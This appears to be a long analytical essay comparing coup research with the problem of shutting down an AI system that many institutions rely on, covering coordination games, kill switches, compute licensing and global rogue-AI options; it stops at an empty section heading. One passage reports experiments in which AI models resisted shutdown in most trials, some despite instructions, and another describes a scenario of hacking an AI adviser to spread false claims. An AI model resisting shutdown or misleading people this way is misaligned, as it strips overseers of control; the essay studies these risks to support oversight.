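# What research on coups implies about shutting down an AI system that many institutions depend on

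## The question, and what a coup has to do with it

Shutting down an AI system means stopping it from running or cutting off all its users, not just one customer. This is harder when many organisations rely on the system. Suppose regulators suspect that an AI system is dangerous, but thousands of hospitals, banks and government agencies use it every day to schedule operations, screen payments and process claims. The operator, the company that runs the system, could stop it on its own machines but refuses to while its customers still want the service. Any hospital can disconnect, but if it does so alone, its waiting lists grow, its staff return to methods they have half forgotten, and the system keeps running, so the suspected danger remains. If the others disconnect on the same day, the operator has little reason to keep the system running, and the hospital's sacrifice achieves something.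 Each institution would therefore leave if it expected the rest to leave, but stays until it does.

Writers on AI risk have described other obstacles to a shutdown. The blog post *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* argues that no simple off switch exists by default and that a shutdown could disrupt a society that had come to depend on the system. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that strong systems run across many computers, so they cannot be shut off in one place. The hospital in the example has a further problem. It would accept the disruption if it could count on the others, but it cannot. Political scientists know this problem from studying coups.

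### What counts as a coup

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military, or by other elites inside the state apparatus, to unseat the chief executive. The attempt must be overt, so plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify repression, do not count. The people who make it must come from within the state, which excludes popular revolutions and the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979. The target must be the chief executive, so Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over poor food rations staged a mutiny rather than a coup attempt. The definition also excludes "self-coups", in which a leader seizes extra powers while in office.

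A coup does not have to be violent, and Powell and Thyne observe that most attempts are bloodless. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. By these rules they found 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. If most of these attempts were bloodless, something other than fighting must have decided many of them.

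### Power that rests on cooperation

Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argues that power "is not intrinsic" to rulers and has to come from the society they govern. Rulers need people who accept their authority and obey, people with the skills to run things, money and materials, and police or soldiers willing to punish the disobedient. All of these depend on other people's cooperation. A single refusal does little harm, since the ruler can deal with isolated opponents one by one. In Sharp's account, the danger to a ruler normally becomes serious only when large numbers of people withhold their help at the same time, usually through groups and institutions that can act independently.

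Much of this carries over to a widely used AI system. The incumbent, which others are trying to remove, is the ruler in a coup and the AI system with its operator in a shutdown. The operator gets revenue from customers, computing power from data centres and permission from governments. Supporters defect when they stop cooperating. The operator loses one account if one hospital defects and its whole business if nearly all customers do.

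An AI system can keep running with no customers, so somebody still has to switch it off, unlike a ruler, who stops being a ruler when nobody obeys. Coup research therefore applies most directly to cases like the opening one, where the people who could switch the system off hold back because so many institutions rely on it.

### A game with two outcomes

The political scientist Naunihal Singh built a theory of coups on this mutual dependence in the book *Seizing Power*. A review at Good Authority, a political science site, contrasts Singh's view of a coup as a coordination game with two more familiar views, that a coup is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. In a coordination game, each person has "an incentive to do what others are doing" and so chooses according to beliefs about what the others will do. The reviewer had earlier used opinion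 surveys to argue that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because most citizens rejected military rule, and now concedes that this was the wrong way to reason.

This table shows how such a game works. The numbers come from the "stag hunt" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each. Here a hospital and a bank each decide whether to disconnect from a suspect AI system, and the system stops only if both do. Each cell lists the hospital's payoff first and the bank's second, and higher numbers are better.

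| | Bank disconnects | Bank stays connected |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital disconnects** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hospital stays connected** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the hospital expects the bank to disconnect, it does better by disconnecting too (a payoff of 4 rather than 3). If it expects the bank to stay, it does better by staying (3 rather than 0). The bank reasons the same way. Both disconnecting and both staying are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither party gains by changing only its own choice. Both parties would prefer that they both disconnect, but they can still end up both staying.

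Uncertainty about what others will do favours staying connected. If a hospital thinks the bank is as likely to leave as to stay, it can expect 2 from disconnecting (the average of 4 and 0) and a sure 3 from staying connected. Adding institutions makes the problem worse if all of them must leave for the shutdown to succeed. If ten others decide independently, and each is as likely to leave as to stay, the chance that all ten leave is about one in a thousand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only "a very trusting fool" would go ahead in a game of that kind. A real shutdown may need only some large share of institutions to leave, which improves the odds but doesn't remove the problem.

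Bank runs have the same structure, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, includes them among its standard cases. Depositors leave their money in a bank while they expect others to do the same, and rush to withdraw it once they expect a run. Either expectation tends to be self-fulfilling. Even depositors with no complaint against the bank may withdraw their money for fear of being last in the queue.

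### How a prisoner's dilemma differs

People often describe any failure to act together as a prisoner's dilemma. In the story behind the name, a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. Each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept silent. The table above becomes a prisoner's dilemma with one change. Suppose the two institutions are rival banks, and a bank that stays connected while its rival disconnects wins the rival's customers, raising its payoff from 3 to 5. Staying is then better than leaving whether the rival leaves (5 against 4) or stays (3 against 0), so both banks stay and get 3, although each would get 4 if both left.

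How to bring about a shutdown depends on which game the institutions are in. In the coordination game, a hospital will disconnect once it is confident that the bank will too. That confidence doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a bank that is sure its rival will leave gains by staying and taking the rival's customers. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine for staying connected.

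Moving in turn, where the second party can see what the first has done, also separates the two games. In the coordination game the bank follows once it sees the hospital leave, and the hospital, foreseeing this, can safely go first. In the prisoner's dilemma the second bank would stay connected and profit, so the first never moves. (With thousands of institutions even the coordination game is less forgiving, since an early leaver may bear its losses for a long time before enough others follow.)

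Real institutions probably face a mixture. One hospital gains little from another's outage, while a trading firm might gain a lot from a competitor's. *The Tragedy of Productivity* leaves a similar question open about developers and states that might slow AI development for safety. It argues, without deriving the claim, that each has an incentive to accelerate, but it allows that they may instead face an assurance problem, which is another name for the kind of coordination game in the first table.

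### Common knowledge and focal points

If the payoffs are those in the first table, the hospital needs a reason to be confident about what the bank will do. Its own belief that the AI system is dangerous is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates what is missing. Every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may believe that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud to the class, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Philosophers and game theorists call such a fact common knowledge.

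Announcing what everyone already knows can change how people behave, and a second example in the same entry shows how. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Both diners already knew this, since each can see the other. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other diner would have seen no sauce, realised that she was the messy one herself, and wiped her face at once. The other diner did not, so each concludes that both faces are messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Without the announcement, neither could have concluded anything from the other's failure to move.

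Thousands of institutions could be in the students' position, each privately worried about the AI system and unsure whether the others are. A public finding by a regulator could make the danger common knowledge. But the hospital in the table needs to know what the bank will do about the danger, and the finding alone would not establish that.

Institutions that all want to leave together must still settle on a time. The economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of choice with a simple game, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in which two people each name heads or tails and both win a prize if their answers match. Neither answer is better, so the players need a signal that both recognise and that aligns their expectations of each other. Schelling called such signals focal points. In another of his examples, a couple who get separated in a department store without a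 meeting plan each look for a place so obvious that it must be obvious to both. Midnight on a date named by a regulator could be a focal point for a shutdown, but "as soon as practicable" could not, because every institution would read it differently.

### Coup research in the discussion of AI

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, has already applied Singh's theory to a different question about AI, which is how people might use it to seize power. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he starts by assuming that soldiers do not want to kill their compatriots and would rather be on the winning side. Officers may hate a regime and still enforce its orders, because each expects the others to enforce them. Coup makers try to change that expectation by seizing a radio station and prominent buildings and announcing that the senior generals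 support them. Every hour without a public denial makes the announcement more believable.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked how a third of an army could beat the other two thirds. Davidson replied that it could not if the two thirds knew that they were all loyal. If they do not know this, even a tenth of the army may be enough, provided that it silences the key commanders and nobody contradicts its claim to have won. The country can then end up with an outcome that most soldiers like less than the old one. The same logic would apply to a shutdown. Institutions could keep running a system that most of them privately think is dangerous, or abandon one that most of them privately think is safe, because each has misjudged what the others think.

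In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on other people to fight, administer and produce, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace those people. In one of their scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. The scenario is about people seizing power, but it suggests a difficulty for a shutdown too, since institutions that take advice from a suspect system might be relying on it to know what the other institutions intend.

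Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* makes the closest earlier comparison between removing a leader and shutting down an AI system, though it does not draw on coup research. The essay, written shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated chief executive Sam Altman, argues that similar pressures would protect an AI system the economy had come to rely on. Shareholders and customers would suffer specific losses from a shutdown, while its benefit, a lower chance of some unknown disaster, would be spread across everyone on Earth.

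Applying Singh's research to the removal of an AI system therefore relies largely on inference. The reasoning about the payoff tables holds for any parties whose interests match the numbers. The historical evidence, however, comes from soldiers and politicians who decided within hours or days, often at the risk of prison or death. A hospital board risks cancelled operations and lawsuits, may have weeks to decide, and can consult other hospitals openly. It is an open empirical question whether the board's incentives are similar enough to an officer's for the findings to apply.

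### Mechanics and legitimacy

Powell and Thyne define coups as illegal to distinguish them from ordinary political pressure, but shutting down an AI system need not be illegal. When General Anupong bluntly advised the Thai prime minister, Somchai, to step down amid mass protests in 2008, it did not count as a coup because he was trying to influence politics by legal means. A regulator that orders a shutdown under a statute, or a bank that ends a contract on the agreed terms, also acts within the law. Other ways of disabling a system, such as sabotaging a data centre, could well be crimes. Sharp likewise allows that non-cooperation may be legal or illegal. The similarity in how supporters coordinate does not show whether a removal is justified. A coup in a working democracy also destroys democratic government, which the shutdown of a commercial service does not.

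Legality also makes a shutdown easier to carry out than a coup in most respects. Plotters have to recruit in secret and cannot ask every officer for an opinion, whereas a regulator can publish its evidence, consult the institutions and name a date months ahead. Lawful authority still does not guarantee that others will cooperate. OpenAI's board had the formal power to replace its chief executive, but it reversed its decision to do so under pressure from the people around it. One reader of the Second Thoughts essay interpreted the episode differently, arguing that people had supported the board while they assumed it had a good reason and turned against it when no reason appeared.

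## Which shutdowns need many parties to act together

In the opening example, the operator could stop the AI system alone but refuses to, which is why the hospitals and banks matter. Other systems run in places that no single party controls. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity, according to *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in RTL Today. Systems at the first level are centralised and entirely under their operator's control, and an emergency shutdown is possible in theory and in practice. Systems at the other two levels are decentralised. People have given AI programs permission to act on other software, files, machines or whole systems, which makes stopping everything much more difficult.

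In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, draws a similar contrast. He says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable", while a global one is "an almost impossible thing to do". Most real systems fall between the two.

### One operator on its own servers

In the simplest case, a company runs its AI system on machines it owns. It can stop the software, cut the servers' power or disconnect them from the network without any customer's agreement.

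If the company refuses, others may be able to stop the system from outside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence of responses that starts with the developer and its cloud provider, then moves to the data centre, the network firms and finally the electricity utility. If all the copies are in one building, whoever runs that building can stop them without the developer's help. But the fallback measures are slower and less precise. Compelling an unwilling data centre operator may require a court order. Blocking every network path means reaching many private companies, and the system stays connected if even one is missed. Cutting the electricity may not work either, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

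### Several cloud providers or licensees

Many AI systems run on machines that their developer does not own. A developer that rents servers from several cloud providers can still stop every copy itself if it controls the software. If it refuses, or has given control to someone else, each provider or licensee has to stop the copies it runs.

Anthropic described such a handover to a US appeals court in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company argued it had no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon had deployed them. Newsday (2026) says the filing concerned Anthropic's model Claude on classified military networks. The company was fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had reason to stress how little control it kept. If its account is right, only the Pentagon could stop those copies.

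Commercial licences can have the same effect. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on leased machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the adapted system or its hardware, so the developer might be unable to shut the system down even if it were willing to.

One refusal matters more here than in the first case. Suppose that providers in three countries host the same system and two of them stop. The third keeps serving its own customers and can take on as many of the others' as its capacity allows. It profits from refusing, as the rival bank did in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, so assuring it that the other two will stop does not solve the problem. Somebody has to penalize refusal, and a government can usually do that only to companies within its reach. People raise the same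 worry about AI development in general. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch, amid the objection that systems built in the United States would overtake the country anyway.

### A system with permissions inside other organisations' software

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks with some independence. A hospital might let one read its records, book operating theatres and order supplies. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power, but that this becomes harder once the agent has acted outside its original environment.

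If the operator won't stop the agents, each organisation has to withdraw the accounts, passwords and digital keys it gave them. Software companies have begun to sell tools for this. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft has developed an "Agent Kill Switch" that targets the resources agents need to work. If one organisation refuses, the agents stay active in its systems and in any partner's systems they can reach from there.

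Finding the right people can also take time. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a particular switch, whether or not that is the developer. Before ordering a shutdown, officials have to work out where the problem comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who owns that measure and how to contact them. A provider can block a malicious customer by closing one account, but stopping an agent that is loose in many organisations may require using several switches at once, with different owners.

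This case resembles the hospital's choice in the opening example, because the dependent institutions do the disconnecting. It is somewhat more favourable to a shutdown, because a hospital that withdraws an agent's permissions protects its own records whatever the bank does. The hospital therefore gains something by leaving even if no other institution does, whereas in the earlier payoff table it gained 0.

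### Openly published weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer that has published the weights can take down its download page and stop its own service, but it can't recall the copies other people have downloaded. PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions*, an older article, describes Microsoft and Meta executives avoiding the question when a House of Lords committee asked whether they could recall an unsafe model.

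A complete shutdown would require every holder to delete or stop using the weights, including holders whom nobody has identified. Searching for large data centres would miss some of them, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it. A single holder who refuses can also pass the weights on to others.

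The comparison with coups is weakest for models with published weights. A coup succeeds when enough people defect to remove the ruler, and the remaining loyalists then lose their power too. But a few remaining users can keep a model running indefinitely if its weights are published. If hospitals and banks withdrew together, they would end their own dependence on the model and perhaps most of the harm it could do, but the model would not be fully shut down.

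The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill before the US Congress, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their systems and cut off users. It covers companies that operate a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Such a company could stop its own service, but that would not disable copies on other people's machines. When officials later revise the definitions, they would have to consider how developers release their weights.

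### Stopping a system everywhere at once

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) analyses what a government could do if a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world. It considers only emergencies that threaten catastrophe, which are far more serious than a suspect hospital scheduling system. Vermeer chose three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, and left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

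One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with strong pulses, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the Earth's land. The effect on computers would be hard to predict because buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut it about tenfold. The damage to the electricity grid could be enormous. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate, unless someone had convinced them otherwise beforehand.

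Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The large backbone networks would all have to stop announcing the routes that carry traffic. Most of these companies are probably based outside the United States.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even if all twelve stopped, stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day.
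- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest internet exchange points, where networks connect to each other, along with key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. More than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of cables exist, so some traffic would continue.

At best, any of these would contain the AI system, and somebody would still have to remove it. The remaining option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the system for computing power or delete it from infected machines. Vermeer rates these tools as more likely to work, but they are speculative and could themselves get out of control.

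Vermeer picked these options because one country might be able to use them alone. Yet the internet shutdowns depend on companies and governments elsewhere, and the nuclear option depends on other nuclear powers holding back. Vermeer concludes that planning with partners before a crisis could make other responses possible, such as rapid local and national shutdowns. Each of these might only require unplugging a cable, but it would be hard to get enough people in enough countries to do it at about the same time.

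### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

In all the shutdowns described so far, the system keeps running unless somebody acts. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests reversing this default. He told Hall that each data centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives a detailed design for such a chip. It contains thousands of small circuits, each responsible for an essential part of the chip's work. Each circuit has a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip is switched on. To raise it, the circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever has authority to approve further use. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence valid only for that number,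 so nobody can reuse an old licence. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and the circuit stops doing its part when it reaches zero. Petrie calculates that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Petrie argues that the reversed default is needed because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are offline, shielded or in unknown places. This makes the design most useful in the harder cases above. For example, it could stop published weights from running on licensed chips even if nobody knew who had downloaded them. Other proposals use the same idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that expire after a set amount of computation, partly to make stolen or smuggled chips less useful. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025)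 presents such licences as a way for governments or international bodies to pause large-scale AI development.

Petrie also suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence, to guard against theft of the signing keys. The more signatures a licence needs, the fewer refusals it takes to stop the chips. If *k* of *n* key holders must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough. With five holders and three required signatures, any three can force a stop by refusing. If all five must sign, any one of them can. Refusing to act, which would keep an ordinary system running, helps to stop this one. But a mistaken or malicious key holder might also be able to halt every hospital that relies on the chips.

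The length of a licence involves a similar choice. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would allow a very fast stop, but a brief network failure would also stop the chips. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a lost connection, but a shutdown could then take days too. Regular expiry might also help coordination, because everyone would know the renewal date in advance and it could become a focal point for deciding whether to continue.

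Licensing would take years to cover most AI systems, because the design is for future chips and those already in use would keep working without it. As described, the circuits count operations without identifying the model that performs them, so withholding licences would also stop harmless services that run on the same chips. Petrie leaves open who should decide on renewals. Whoever decides would come under pressure from the institutions that need the chips, but would have to approve continued operation repeatedly, since the chips would stop without a renewal.

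### An international off switch for AI development

Some proposals aim at a whole field of activity instead of one AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls on governments to build an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment on demand. It would include ways to monitor advanced chips and enforce restrictions on their use. Countries could build the Off Switch without having agreed to a "Halt", the agenda's term for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI.

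Barnett and Scher favour an eventual Halt because they believe the current course of AI development could well lead to human extinction. They expect a Halt to allow more careful development and to have international legitimacy, but they concede that it would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy. One of their open research questions is how to create a common understanding of the risks and persuade countries to take part. An Off Switch would therefore need a good deal of coordination before anyone could use it, but this could happen without the time pressure of an emergency.

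### Being able to stop a system and being willing to

A common objection to all this planning is that people can simply switch off a dangerous AI system. President Trump has hinted at this view, saying that we "always have something to stop them", Axios reports. Switching a system off is technically possible when it runs on its operator's own servers.

A common reply is that AI systems might resist being shut down. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable AI agent that shuts down when asked and does not try to prevent the request. Many arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume that this is difficult. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this assumption needs much more support than it has received, at least for the situations that matter most, in which an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

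One argument for expecting an AI system to resist shutdown is that an agent can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. Thorstad answers that an agent may have several goals, including respecting what people want, and that a catastrophe would keep it from achieving many of them. The argument therefore also needs premises about which goals agents will have and how they will weigh them.

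The experimental evidence is also limited, in Thorstad's view. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three of the most capable models resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less in two of them, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply, or why they were being shut down. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful was at stake in the task and that a single study cannot support broad conclusions. (Newer models have since replaced the ones in the experiment, so it is weak evidence about current systems in either direction.)

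Thorstad raises similar doubts about mathematical results. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change what the agent expects and prefers. A dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but may drop it when told to. Another result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training places no constraint on how an agent behaves in new situations. Thorstad considers this implausible because current models apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases.

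Thorstad defines the shutdown problem by whether an AI system obeys a request to stop and whether it tries to prevent one. If Thorstad is right, there is less reason to fear that a system would ignore such a request, but people at the hospital still have to decide whether to make it. Vermeer told Hall that incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. Colgan and colleagues likewise list commercial and legal concerns among the reasons a developer might refuse to act, and add that people may not agree quickly enough that a system is out of control.

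Dependence strengthens these incentives. Papernot told AFP that as institutions build AI into their daily work, cutting off its computing power will also stop all the legitimate work that relies on it. An operator that does so can expect complaints from customers, claims for broken contracts and perhaps calls from ministers whose agencies have stopped working. It has much less to lose if its largest customers have already arranged to leave. So even a shutdown that technically needs only one party may in practice wait until many parties act. But an operator convinced of a grave danger could stop the system at once, whatever its customers wanted.

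## Why coups succeed or fail

An army officer who hears that a coup has begun has to guess what others will do, as does a hospital deciding whether to disconnect from an AI system. Naunihal Singh's theory of coups describes how officers make this guess and how plotters influence it.

### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh rejects the two familiar accounts of coups, which treat them as battles won by force or as elections won by popularity. The historian Danny Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) associates the battle account with Edward Luttwak, whose handbook on coups stressed secrecy, speed, good intelligence and tactical skill. Singh objects that the two sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to govern it, so they avoid using their full force. When one side starts to lose, it usually surrenders or flees. The political scientist Beth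 Rabinowitz reports in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that officers also told Singh they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or make them fire on fellow soldiers. Such restraint would explain why most coups involve so little fighting.

A historian of Nazi Germany gave Orbach an example of the election account by describing the failed plot of July 1944 as a ballot in which almost all the generals voted for Hitler. Singh's interviews in Ghana count against this account, because most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they chose.

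In Singh's account, officers back the side they expect most other officers to back. Singh models this choice with a game called the battle of the sexes, named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In a coup, one officer might prefer the plotters and another the president, but neither wants to fight the other. For illustration, suppose each officer gets 2 points if both back that officer's preferred side, 1 point if both back the other side, and 0 if they split. The officer who prefers the president then does better on average by joining the plotters if the other officer is more than two-thirds likely to join them.

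In the earlier table, the hospital and the bank both wanted the AI system gone and only needed confidence in each other. The two officers want different things but may still end up on the same side. Some institutions could be in the officers' position during a shutdown. For example, a hospital that considers the AI system safe might disconnect anyway because it does not want to depend on a system that everyone else is abandoning.

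Singh's *Seizing Power* tests the theory on 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. Seven of its eight detailed cases come from Ghana between 1967 and 1981, and the other is the Soviet coup of August 1991. Singh's definitions, as quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), are close to Powell and Thyne's, but they also require that soldiers, police or security forces take part and, for a success, that the new government be substantively different.

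Nobody can measure afterward what thousands of officers expected on the night of a coup, so the statistical part of the book relies on indirect signs, such as the rank of the coup's leaders and the country's history of coups. In *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, a 2022 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, Singh explained that if the last coup succeeded, officers think this one may succeed too and that their colleagues will think so as well. They also worry less that it will lead to a civil war like Spain's, which began with a coup that neither side could finish.

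### Making a fact

Plotters try to make officers believe that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing high-ranking officers into believing that most of the army has gone over to the rebels.

In a July 2016 radio interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook*, Singh said that plotters begin by creating doubt about whether the government is still in charge. They seize the main television or radio stations and shut down the ones they do not need. When governments monopolized broadcasting, plotters could do this by taking one building in the capital, but satellite and cable channels have made it harder. Broadcasts matter because they make an announcement common knowledge among officers. In Singh's view, Twitter spreads information well but privately. He thought it too early to say whether social media would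 change how coups work.

The plotters then announce that they have won. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, they try to convince soldiers that almost everybody in the military supports the coup and that any resistance is minor. Orbach reports that Singh thinks they should not waste airtime arguing that their cause is just. Even the phrase "the military has taken over" is part of the bluff, because a coup is normally a struggle between factions of the military.

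Anyone can claim to have won, so listeners look for signs that the claim is true. Generals who appear on television under their own names will be in serious trouble if the coup fails, so viewers infer that they expect to win. Seizing well-known places also helps. Parliament buildings have no tactical value, Singh said, but whoever holds one looks like the government, and holding the airport has a similar effect. Plotters look stronger when they take over quickly and quietly, because heavy fighting suggests that they are using force to make up for weak support.

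Davidson noted that silence after the announcement helps the plotters. Officers who privately oppose the coup may be waiting for someone else to object first. Commanders who hear no objection support the plotters and help suppress any resistance, so the claim they announced, which was usually false at first, becomes true.

Defenders of a government can use the same method. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and opposed the coup. Singh credits the broadcast with defeating it. The broadcast gave public backing to officers who opposed the coup and gave undecided officers reason to think that others would obey the king.

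Bluffing works best when people have no time to check. Institutions can consult each other, so a false claim that all of them were leaving an AI system would probably not last long. They could also confirm a true claim more easily than people can during a coup.

### Success rates and rank

By most counts, about half of all coup attempts succeed. This rate varies less between datasets than the list of events does. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, compiled a list of 477 military coup attempts by checking Powell and Thyne's cases against other records and news reports. They left out 34 of Powell and Thyne's events, added 37 others, and counted a coup as successful only if the plotters held power for ten days, rather than seven. *Coups and regimes* gives Powell and Thyne's totals as of October 2024. The largest collection, the *Coup d'État Project*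 at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, has 1,161 events, including 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, which the table leaves out.

| Dataset | Period | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 51% |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 48% |
| *Coups and regimes*, from Powell and Thyne | 1950–October 2024 | 491 | 245 | 50% |
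| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

Counting the Cline Center's conspiracies as failures would lower its success rate to 41 per cent. Monty and Donna Marshall's list, which Albrecht and colleagues use for comparison, has 530 attempts up to 2017, about 40 per cent of them successful. The totals also keep changing. The Cline Center added 161 events in two recent updates, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had considered and discarded. Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger in August 2026 and announced that substantial revisions would follow. Success rates vary widely by country. In the October 2024 figures, nine of Haiti's 13 attempts succeeded, but only seven of Argentina's 20.

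Coups succeed more often when their leaders hold higher rank. According to *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July*, Singh found that almost 70 per cent of coups led from the top of the military (usually by generals) succeeded, compared with just over 40 per cent of those from the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) and under 30 per cent of those from the bottom (captains and below, including enlisted soldiers).

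The battle account does not easily explain this. If firepower decided coups, officers in the middle ranks should do best, because they have the most direct control over troops and tanks. Singh argues that generals have the connections and influence to make a coup look certain to succeed. But generals can also order large forces into action, and they know how the government plans to defend itself, so rank is only a rough measure of a plotter's influence on what other officers expect.

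Albrecht and colleagues classify the leaders by political position instead. Elite officers are those who already belong to the political leadership, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta. All others are combat officers, whatever their rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel when he led Egypt's coups of 1952 and 1954. They count the 1952 coup as a combat officers' coup, although a general took part, and the 1954 coup as an elite coup, because Nasser by then sat on the junta. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts (146 of 191) and combat officers in 29 per cent (83 of 286).

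This way of classifying leaders also changes who appears to be behind most coups. Combat officers led 60 per cent of the attempts in this dataset, but when Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023) sorted the leaders of 474 coups by rank in *Coup leaders*, high-ranking officers were the largest group. Many generals hold no political power, especially in armies that promote officers freely, so they count as senior in *Coup leaders* and as outsiders in this dataset.

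Coups by insiders succeed more often, but they tend to change less. Albrecht and colleagues studied authoritarian governments in the year of a coup attempt and the two years after it. Attempts by combat officers were associated with a rise of about 105 per cent in the likelihood of a transition to democracy, while attempts by elite officers had no significant effect. Attempts by combat officers also made it about seven times more likely that one authoritarian regime would replace another, and attempts by elite officers made it more than ten times more likely. Elite officers usually want to rearrange the ruling coalition in their favour, as Hafez al-Assad did in Syria in 1970, or to block reforms that threaten them.

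Similarly, an AI operator's largest customers and investors may be best placed to bring about a shutdown, but they also have the most reason to want a close substitute running soon afterwards. Replacing the system would be enough if the fault were specific to that system, but would achieve little if regulators were worried about every system of that type.

### Failures that the theory has to explain

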